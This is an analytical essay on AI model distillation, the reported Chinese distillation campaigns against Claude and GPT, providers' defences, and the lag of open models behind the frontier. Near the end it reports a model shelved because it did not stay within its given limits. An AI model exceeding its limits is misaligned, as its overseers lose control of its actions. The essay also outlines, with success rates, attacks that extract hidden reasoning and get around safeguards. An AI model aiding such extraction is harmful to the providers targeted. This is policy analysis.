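Developers therefore usually continue with reinforcement learning. The student attempts many problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This takes a lot of compute and many checkable problems, but the student practises on situations that arise from its own actions. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) argues that constant distillation from the strongest closed models is probably a large part of how open models keep up, but that it's becoming less relevant because later-stage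 training now relies more on a model's own experience. Lambert knows such training first-hand from working on the Olmo models, but this is his judgement, not an experimental result.

Reinforcement learning is inefficient because a long attempt might receive only a single "right" or "wrong". *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025), an article for the company Thinking Machines, describes a method that gives feedback on every token. The student writes its own attempt and the teacher scores it. The penalty for each token is ln q − ln p, where q is the student's probability for that token and p is the teacher's. In the table of digits, the penalty for answering "7" at T = 1 would be about 5.9, since the student gave that answer a probability of 4.7% and the teacher only 0.01%. The penalty for answering "2" would be close to zero. Lu argues that this feedback uses compute much more efficiently.

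The most efficient kind of distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Anyone can get these from a model with open weights, and a leading company can get them from its own models, but its rivals usually can't. So the method favours the leader, which can use it to make cheap versions of its own frontier model. It also makes open releases more valuable to followers. Interconnects reports that Nvidia's Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open models, so copying also goes from Chinese to American companies.

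### OpenAI's comparison of traces and summaries

On 20 November 2026, OpenAI described an experiment on how much a student model gains from its teacher's hidden reasoning traces. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, every training run started from the same pretrained student. One version learned from what users can normally see (final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use), and the other from the teacher's exact traces. The training tasks were in programming and defensive cybersecurity, according to a Spanish press report, OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

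After the initial fine-tuning, the student model with exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. OKDiario reports that after both students went through reinforcement learning, the one with exact traces was ahead only at the highest amount of compute tested, and the other did better with less compute.

"Compute" here could refer to training or to answering. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets". An inference budget is the amount of calculation a model may use while answering, so the condition probably concerns how long the student could think during the test. The two reports differ slightly on whether the advantage appeared at one budget or several. OKDiario's is more specific, but neither gives the size of the differences.

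One possible explanation is that exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which helps only when the student has room to do so. The experiment as reported doesn't test this guess. If it's right, exact traces would matter most to a well-funded follower working on long, difficult tasks, where followers lag most.

OpenAI ran the study on its own models and has a commercial interest in showing that hidden traces are worth protecting. The study concluded that protecting them may limit the transfer of cyber skills. The reversal at lower budgets is somewhat more believable because it doesn't support that conclusion. But outside researchers can't repeat the experiment without the hidden traces.

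The comparison is also limited to measuring the extra value of exact traces over summaries, because both students learned from the teacher. It doesn't measure how much either gained from distillation as a whole. A company that lost access to the traces could still learn from visible answers, and the results at lower budgets suggest that this could provide most of the benefit.

### Protecting a model from imitation

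Providers can hide or summarise a model's reasoning, train the model to refuse requests for it, and look for accounts that seem to be collecting training data. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, automated attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

These figures measure how well the traces stay secret, but not how much a student can still learn. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that look effective right after distillation fail once the student has had reinforcement learning. It also found that students using easily available data then improve as much as students trained on full hidden traces. This suggests less protection than OpenAI's result, which showed a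 remaining advantage at the highest budget. The two results are not directly comparable, since OpenAI measured cyber skills, but both indicate that tests made immediately after distillation exaggerate the value of hidden traces.

RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical protections alone are unlikely to change the incentives to distill, even if they make distillation more expensive or the student models worse. This is a policy argument, but the experiments give it some support. Customers who can see useful answers can also collect them as training data, and a provider can prevent this entirely only by not selling access.

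### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A student that perfectly matched one teacher's outputs would be exactly as good as the teacher. To do better, it needs information from one of several other possible sources.

Several teachers can be better than one. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks of the same size and averaged their predictions. A typical single network classified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly, the group of ten 61.1%, and a student no larger than a single network, trained on the group's predictions, 60.8%. A follower can do something similar by collecting answers from several leading companies. According to Interconnects, the Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models.

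Selection could also make a student more reliable than its teacher. Suppose a teacher solves each problem of a certain kind in 30% of its attempts. If a developer collects eight attempts at each problem and keeps only the correct ones, it will have solutions to about 94% of the problems. A student trained on these could become more reliable than the teacher was on a single attempt. This requires an easy way to check answers, so it is more promising for mathematics and programming than for political judgement or military planning.

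Reinforcement learning also isn't inherently limited to the teacher's level, because the reward depends on whether an attempt succeeds, not whether it resembles the teacher's. But the follower must use its own compute for this, and the leader has more.

### How much distillation shortens the real lag

Experiments measure savings in data or compute, while the argument about concentration depends on months. The formula for the lag gives a rough conversion. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of s, it shortens the lag by ln s / (ln f + ln g) years, where f is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a capability and g is the yearly growth of the follower's compute. The leader's advantage in compute drops out. With g = 5, the formula gives:

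| Saving in compute (s) | Months saved if f = 3 | Months saved if f = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 5-fold | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| 100-fold | 20 | 16 |

A "several-fold" saving could therefore mean anything from about two to seven months. The MATH results suggest a saving of at least about a hundredfold, but even a hundredfold saving can't apply to ability in general. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need only a tenfold saving to catch up, so a hundredfold saving would put it far ahead of the leader, and no follower is far ahead.

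The formula also leaves out a delay specific to distillation. However large the saving, a follower can't start collecting the teacher model's answers until it has access to that model, and then it has to train. If the leader keeps its best model private for six months, a follower that relies on distilling it can't start until those six months are over.

To measure the effect of distillation properly, researchers would need two otherwise identical companies, one of which never used a rival's outputs. No such pair exists, and it's often unclear what would count as using a rival's outputs. Interconnects gives the example of a developer that uses a GPT model to create training data for a small tool that turns PDFs into clean text, runs it on a huge number of documents and trains a new model on the result. GPT contributed to the new model, but nobody could say how much.

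Opinions about the size of the effect vary. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to Infobae. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries the same Reuters investigation, says that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Both could be right, since a follower can narrow the gap considerably without copying everything.

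Even a good estimate of what distillation contributes now would not show what would happen without it. A follower that lost access could pay people to write training examples, spend more on reinforcement learning or learn from open models, so its lag would probably grow by less than the time distillation had saved. The lag might later shrink. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could hold back original research and leave developers dependent on the leaders' progress. The investor Kevin Xu makes a similar argument, reported in Interconnects, that cutting Chinese companies off would widen the United States' lead in the short term but might force those companies to learn the techniques they need to take the lead.

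## Distillation campaigns reported by AI companies

OpenAI has complained since early 2025 that rivals distil its models without permission, and by February 2026 other American developers were making similar complaints. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs.

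### The record from February to October 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic reported much larger numbers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (about 150,000). Most of the requests concerned coding, tool use and reasoning through long tasks.

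Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses, request records and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. So a company that already has access can start copying a new model almost at once, and most of its delay comes from collecting the model's answers and training on them.

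On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of similar campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the agencies said the activity dated back to at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

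Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the company's accusations to seven developers. The counts below are Anthropic's, and the daily averages are those counts divided by the number of days in each period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
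| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic gave no counts for MiniMax or for SenseTime, which it said had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. The five counts add up to about 190 million, more than eleven times the February total. Some of the increase may be due to better detection rather than more distillation.

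An exchange also doesn't always produce training data. Anthropic says that Alibaba and Z.ai used Claude for research work, such as building training environments and judging other models' outputs. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the answers for training.

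If this is true, anyone who judged these models through the companies' own services may have credited the models with good answers that came from Claude. Nobody has shown that this affected a published benchmark. Tests on downloaded weights avoid the problem, and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 that way.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September, describes a much smaller campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which began in the first week of July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that over 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It linked a core group of the users to people associated with Moonshot AI, but wasn't sure that all the users were working together. It didn't give a success rate, name the models targeted or state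 how many of the users had links to Moonshot. Alibaba sent Claude about 200 times as many requests on an average day, although OpenAI counted only requests that fitted an extraction pattern.

In late October the technology news site The Information reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that two new models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgrade of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dated 17 October, had relied heavily on the outputs of GPT-6 Astra. None of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters, according to its summary in The Indian Express. The July campaign supports this report only indirectly, because OpenAI didn't release Astra until September.

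### How strong the evidence is

Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 through distillation, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said then that it was "too early" to tell. Even if Moonshot's denial is true, the company may have used some of a rival's outputs. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American agencies' advisory the day after it appeared, saying that the accusations had no factual or legal grounds and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique.

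Outsiders can't check the accusations properly, because the accusers have published counts and descriptions but not the underlying logs. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data for the Astra claims, and that similar outputs alone don't prove one company trained on another's model.

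The accusers also have something to gain, since they compete with the companies they accuse and Anthropic has long supported limits on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for those limits because doing it at scale requires advanced chips. According to TechInformed, Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, suggested that one possible reason for publishing then was to build a case against further chip sales.

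Some American companies also distill competitors' models. In court, OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, and he answered "Partly". Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. He objects to how the Chinese campaigns gained access to the models, and would call them jailbreaking or abuse rather than distillation.

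The central accusation is still probably true. Anthropic made specific claims about named companies, and it says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic, which is a lot of revenue to give up for a false claim. Reuters found Chinese documents that describe training on American models' answers, so the evidence doesn't come only from American developers. Independent researchers also showed in early July that hidden reasoning could leak from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models, though this proves only that such extraction was possible. The evidence that Chinese companies collected a great deal of data is fairly good, but the evidence for how much their models improved as a result is much weaker, because American companies can't see a rival's training in their own logs.

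### How much the campaigns could have contributed

The largest campaigns appear, by a rough calculation, to have collected far more data than basic distillation needs. Epoch AI's figure of 100 billion tokens for MiniMax's 13 million exchanges works out to about 7,700 tokens per exchange. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total over a trillion tokens, nearly 300 times what Epoch AI thinks is enough to distil DeepSeek R1. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

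DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report would come to only about 1.2 billion tokens. Distillation can't explain much of DeepSeek's ability unless DeepSeek also had other sources, such as other companies' models or campaigns that Anthropic missed.

The amount of data collected is also a poor predictor of which company has the better model. Alibaba sent Claude about eight times as many requests a day as Z.ai, yet Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was only half a point ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on the ECI in July. The comparison is crude because some of the exchanges came too late to affect either model, and Z.ai may have collected more from other American companies. But it suggests that, beyond some point, more data of this kind adds little.

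Anthropic claimed in February that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but gave no figure. The same day, Lambert argued in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation matters a lot but less than it used to, a more moderate view than either side's.

The formula for the lag gives a very rough share. If a follower has 1/k of the leader's compute and distillation cuts the compute it needs by a factor of s, distillation removes this fraction of the lag:

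share removed = ln s / ln k

The share of the lag that distillation removes does not depend on the rates of progress. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, a twofold compute saving removes 30% of the lag and a fivefold saving removes 70%. Epoch AI infers a "several-fold" saving. If that means between twofold and fivefold, distillation could account for 30% to 70% of the catching up. This estimate rests on the same weak evidence as the savings, and it assumes that a follower without distillation would do nothing else to compensate.

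### The new defences as a natural experiment

During 2026, leading American developers restricted followers' access to their models' reasoning traces in stages. This created a natural experiment, in which events outside researchers' control change one factor and researchers look at what happens next.

Anthropic introduced most of its restrictions on distillation with Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. On 12 October, its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99% less data. The company combined filters, faster bans, limits on how reasoning traces can be reused and, from 24 September, charges for some blocked requests. It had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of a campaign's start. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*,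 Anthropic considers the system about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to build biological weapons, and says it blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

Anthropic made these measurements itself, on its own platform. *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, from the French technology site KultureGeek, notes that the results don't show that distillers have given up or that they aren't using other providers. The measurements also leave out any data taken without Anthropic noticing. Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how long the protections will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, one of the main limits covered only new accounts on Fable 5.1 and three other models, and applied to every account only with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

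Even the largest reduction might leave enough data to learn from. If Alibaba did collect over a trillion tokens in three months, a 99% cut would leave it with about 12 billion, nearly three times Epoch AI's figure for distilling R1. Copying a newer model that works for hours at a time may take much more data than copying R1 did, and a smaller follower would have less data to spare. But cutting the data by 90% or 99% would probably reduce what the student model learns by a far smaller percentage.

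Companies blocked from copying one model could also turn to another. Sources cited by IBTimes UK say that Anthropic's restrictions pushed the Chinese companies towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. Anthropic says it directly observed one such switch, in which Z.ai tried to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model, then gave up and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Z.ai was preparing GLM-5.3 at the time, and that a US government centre later assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open model at cyber tasks.

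The dates are less consistent with a complete switch. The July campaign that OpenAI reported began two months before Fable 5.1, and Asianet Newsable reports that distillation on OpenAI's platform increased significantly over the summer. The American agencies thought Chinese companies had used all four leading American model families. The followers were most likely already learning from several of them and shifted towards whichever was easiest.

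OpenAI then strengthened its own protection with GPT-6.2 Astra, presented on 17 November. In OpenAI's tests, according to OKDiario, the success rate of attacks fell to 0.2% for reasoning from earlier requests, and from 22.9% to 0.9% for reasoning from the current request. If those rates apply to single attempts, an attacker would need about 500 attempts for each trace from an earlier request, up from about two. Copying would then be far more expensive, but still possible. OpenAI simulated these attacks and didn't measure what real distillers obtained, so the figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 90 to 99%.

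### The effect on the lag so far

If distillation is the main reason followers are close behind, their lag should grow after they lose access. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about 8 to 10 months behind if it saves nothing by learning from others. Even a follower that stops improving falls behind by only one month per month, so one that is four months behind today would need at least four to six months to fall that far back. Counting from OpenAI's stronger protection on 17 November, the full effect could appear between mid-March and mid-May 2027 at the earliest. Data that followers had already collected would delay it further.

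The early measurements do not show the gap to the frontier growing. In Raschka's series, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out after Anthropic's restrictions began, was a month closer to the frontier at release than Kimi K3 was in the summer.

If The Information is right that Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag shows that one leading company's defences achieve little while another's model remains easy to copy. If Moonshot did not rely heavily on it, the company stayed close with much less help than its accusers suppose, unless it was still using data it had collected earlier. Either way, Anthropic's restrictions alone had no visible effect on the lag. It is still unknown what would happen if all the leading companies restricted access at once.

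A longer lag in 2027 would be hard to attribute to the defences, because other things changed at the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their protections together with better models, so a large jump in capability could widen the gap by itself. Limits on Chinese companies' access to chips and computing services could also slow followers. Artificial Analysis altered its index twice within two months of Fable 5.1's release, and Epoch AI then changed its statistical method, so anyone comparing scores from before and after the defences has to recalculate the older ones first.

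A lag that stayed short would be just as ambiguous, because followers can still collect visible answers. OpenAI's experiment with two student models suggests that these answers are very useful for training even without the hidden reasoning. Followers can also learn from open models or buy other people's conversations, as SenseTime allegedly did.

Comparing followers with each other might reveal more than tracking their average lag over time. Amazon, for example, appears in none of these accusations, and its open model Ergo was more than three months further behind the frontier at release than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The difference is consistent with distillation playing a large role, but Amazon may have put less effort into reaching the frontier, and it may also have trained on other models' outputs.

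Comparing skills would be another useful check. The campaigns concentrated on coding and tool use, so if distillation matters most there, followers should lose ground in those skills before, for example, competition mathematics. Kimi K3.1 Pro is strong in command-line work and weak in expert knowledge, which is roughly what one would expect from a follower still learning from a leader's answers, but practice on tasks that a program can check would produce the same pattern.

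## Decisions to publish weights or hold models back

Most people who run an advanced AI model on their own machines can do so only because its developer chose to publish the weights. If a company distils a leading model but keeps the result closed, the public gets no copy. Several companies have changed their minds about publishing since 2024, so open models' short lag behind the frontier depends on a few companies' current strategies as well as their skill.

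### Meta's changes of course

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published the essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". According to Epoch AI's summary, he argued that open models protect users' privacy, that outside scrutiny makes them safer and that outside developers would improve Meta's models. That month Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which matched the best closed model of the time. Later there were reports that Meta had discussed dropping its planned open release of another model, Llama 4 Behemoth.

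On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that it was the company's first model without open weights. Anyone could use it on Meta's website and app, but only selected partners could build it into their own software. According to Fortune (2026), this made it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

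Meta changed course again four months later. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a family of small open models designed to run on a laptop, and Zuckerberg published another long essay, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported a promise to open the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks". Meta took 66 days, publishing Muse Spark Open on 15 October. It had built this model from version 1.2 and given it extra safety training because people would run it outside the controls on Meta's own services. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that, by Meta's account, the model met the company's own release criteria.

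Meta is therefore an open developer again, but a more cautious one. It published its strongest model in 2024, but in October 2026 it kept its strongest models, called Muse Wonder, on its own servers, as Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) points out. Muse Spark Open wasn't the best open model either. In Meta's own results, it scored 76.4 on a programming test where Kimi K3 scored 85, although it did better than Kimi K3 at choosing and using tools.

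Meta's closed release in April had little visible effect on the open frontier, because Chinese developers already led it. GLM-5.2 came out in June and Kimi K3 in July, and both were stronger than any earlier open model. An earlier pause in open releases might have mattered more. The timeline in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), lists no important open releases between Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and DeepSeek V3 that December.

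### Partly open developers

Alibaba publishes most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. This made little difference to the public in July 2026, when the closed Qwen3.7-Max was only half a point ahead of the best open model on the ECI. It would matter more if Alibaba took a clear lead. Baidu, another large Chinese company, had been committed to closed models but opened ERNIE 4.5, naming DeepSeek's success as a motive. Epoch AI wasn't sure whether Baidu had gone back to closed weights with ERNIE 5.0.

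Z.ai reportedly delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Lambert's timeline still lists the model under August, so the delay was probably a few weeks at most.

A developer can also publish weights and restrict their use through the licence. Willison (2026) recounts in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that when Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, its only addition to a standard permissive licence required very large commercial products to display the model's name. For K3, Moonshot added a condition that companies selling access to the model need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, but GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review for companies above $10 billion. Google reserved the right to restrict use of its earlier Gemma models remotely, but released Gemma 4 under a standard open-source licence.

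Lambert notes that courts have tested few of these conditions. The conditions probably matter less to the argument about political power than the ability to download the model. A newspaper or parliament that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro for its own work isn't selling it as a service, so it needs no agreement with Moonshot. But the conditions could reduce the number of independent companies that offer the model to people who can't run it themselves.

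### Days from first access to downloadable weights

Even a developer that intends to publish often sells access first. The following table shows the delay for five models with known dates.

| Model | First access | Weights available | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April 2026 | 15 October, as a later version | 190 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | By 17 July | 27 July | About 10 |
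| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral AI) | 6 October | 29 October | 23 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 23 October | 4 November | 12 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December | 1 December | 0 |

Moonshot and the French company Mistral both announced deadlines for publishing their weights and met them. Moonshot promised the K3.1 Pro weights by 4 November, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and published them that day. Mistral promised its weights by the end of October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* describes a launch that offered hosted access and downloads at the same time.

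Except for Meta's, these delays are small next to a lag of several months, but they aren't negligible for the best open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched. Moonshot had started selling access 12 days before it released the weights, so the company itself was at most 52 days behind. During those 12 days, the capability had spread to only one more company, which could have cut off any user. This was elite diffusion, and it became broad diffusion when the weights came out.

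### Why companies publish weights

Publishing weights is a way into a market that other companies already dominate. Customers who might hesitate to rely on an unfamiliar foreign company can download the model and run it themselves. In July 2026 Chinese open models held the top five places by weekly usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Epoch AI warns that OpenRouter's usage data is skewed, since most Claude users, for example, probably don't go through it.

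Open weights also push down prices. Any hosting company can offer an open model, subject to its licence, so no supplier can charge much more than the model costs to run. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, told Axios that for routine work, cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less than the best ones. Low prices hurt companies that depend on selling access to their models but hardly hurt those that earn their money elsewhere. *Meta Sparks A Price War* makes this point about Muse Spark 1.1, whose low price Meta can subsidise from advertising. Zuckerberg complained at the time that other developers' prices had "very high margins".

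Some companies gain directly when AI models are cheap. Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family of open models because it expects customisable AI to increase demand for its chips. Amazon can sell computing power to people who run Ergo. Lambert calls this commoditising your complements, which means lowering the price of whatever customers need alongside your product.

The evidence so far suggests that national strategy is a weaker motive, though companies and officials often appeal to it. In an August essay, Zuckerberg presented American open models as a way to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot and asked Washington for support, according to Fortune (2026). Beijing's city government promoted Kimi K3 in Beijing Fabu's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* before the weights were out. This publicity shows official approval, but not that officials asked for open weights.

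Lambert's list of supporters includes people who want open models because they fear concentrated power, but they mostly don't decide whether a model that costs tens of millions of dollars to train becomes public.

### What would make them stop

Companies that are behind have the strongest commercial reasons to publish their model weights. A follower whose model is slightly worse than the leader's would struggle to charge a high price for it, so it gives up little revenue by publishing, much less than the leader would. Meta withheld its weights when it first had what it regarded as a frontier model, and Alibaba withholds the weights of its best models. If this pattern is general, followers would stop publishing at about the time they caught up.

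Moonshot is the main counterexample. In the company's own tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, and Moonshot published the weights anyway. It may have felt less pressure to keep the model closed because its licence already protects some of its income. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the $20 million condition from K3's licence still applies. If rivals' hosting services took most of Moonshot's customers despite the licence, the company would have a reason to keep its next model closed.

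Safety is another possible reason to stop publishing weights, especially for models with cyber skills. Mistral admits that Large 4 could make real attacks easier, says it has adjusted the safeguards, and offers a specialised variant only to selected partners. Moonshot took a milder approach by removing cybersecurity material from K3.1 Pro's training. But one developer's caution achieves little if another publishes a model with the same skill. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* includes a table of results from Moonshot's internal test of recently discovered software flaws. The October upgrade of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 85.7, higher than K3.1 Pro. Governments could also forbid open releases, which would bind every developer in a country.

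Raschka's series gives a sense of how far a collective stop would set open models back. On 3 December 2026 the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. So if no Chinese developer had published weights since the summer, the lag would have been about six months instead of three.

A follower that stops publishing its weights still has its model. If Moonshot did this, it would compete with Anthropic as strongly as before, and the Chinese government could presumably still get access. But universities, small countries and opposition parties would no longer get a copy they could run without anyone's permission. The measured gap between open and closed models would widen within a few months, while the gap between Chinese and American models would barely change.

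### Capability that stays with the leader

Leading companies also hold back capability. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra widely but, as Axios reported in September, limited its full cyber functions to a small group of testers.

A company can publish a model's results without releasing the model. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web. Rivals can read the papers and train on them, but they can't query the model, and 722 documents are far fewer than the millions of exchanges that distillers collected from Claude.

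Reuters reported in September, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its given limits in internal tests. A company can keep a model it shelves, but an AI that exceeds its instructions is risky for its owner to use too, so it probably adds less to the company's power than its test scores would suggest. Some of the shelved model's gains may have reached customers through GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI presented in November.

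These restrictions delay followers but may not stop them. Cyber skill depends heavily on general programming skill, which followers can still learn from the public versions of these models. In Moonshot's table, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 74.7 on ExploitBench and GPT-6 Astra scores 100. The British and American institutes measured 32% for Kimi K3 on the same test in July. On ExploitGym, which seems harder judging by the scores, K3.1 Pro scores 20.7 and Astra 42.4. Moonshot ran K3.1 Pro's tests itself, so the comparison with July is only rough, but followers' models clearly kept getting better at exploiting software while the leaders withheld their strongest tools.

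### Lag behind the internal frontier

Published lags leave out the time when the leader uses a model privately before releasing it. Suppose a leader finishes a better model every four months and releases each one four months later. If followers match each model four months after its release, the published lag is four months, but the full lag is eight.

| Month | Leader's best internal model | Best public model | Followers' best model |
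|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | Earlier model | Earlier model |
| 4 | B | A | Earlier model |
| 8 | C | B | Equal to A |

In month 8 the followers match model A, which the leader released in month 4, so the published lag is four months. But the leader has had A since month 0, so the followers are eight months behind its internal frontier. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles with each new model, the best public model can complete tasks twice as long as the followers' models can, and the leader's internal model can complete tasks four times as long.

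Followers have private periods too. If the follower had finished its equivalent of A one month before publishing it, the follower itself would be seven months behind. In general:

internal lag = published lag + leader's private period − follower's private period

The subtraction applies only to the follower. Anyone who has to wait for the follower's weights is the full eight months behind. Compared with what published lags imply, a rival company may be closer to the leader when its unreleased models are included, but the public is always further behind.

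Keeping a model private for a long time does the most harm to followers that depend on distillation. A follower that relies on its own training loses nothing if it already knows the method. Whether it knows depends on how well developers guard their methods, and Anthropic is tightening its secrecy. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into such environments to protect its algorithmic secrets.

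### How long internal use lasts

Companies rarely say when they finished a model. The few known dates imply private periods of about six weeks for Mythos Preview, almost four months for o3 and probably for Claude Fable 5, and seven months for GPT-4. The four months in the example are realistic, though near the upper end of the recent cases. The true range is uncertain. These dates are public partly because the models were unusually important, and a company that releases a small update every few weeks probably doesn't hold each one back for months. However, announcement dates give only a minimum for the private period. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which weakens the rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within two weeks. Anthropic may have started from an earlier leak or from its own work.

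Epoch AI measures a lag of four to six months for open models. Adding the six weeks to four months that leading companies use their models privately gives an internal lag of roughly five and a half to ten months, though the followers' own private periods would reduce it. Mathur reports a similar estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thinks Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, while the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Amodei can see at least one company's unreleased models, which outside researchers can't, but Anthropic supports limits on chip sales, which gives him an interest in how large the gap looks.

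Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios treated Kimi K3, released ten weeks later, as evidence of how fast such a lead can shrink. But government tests published the same month found K3 far weaker than the best American models at exploiting software flaws, so Amodei's estimate held up better than the headlines suggested.

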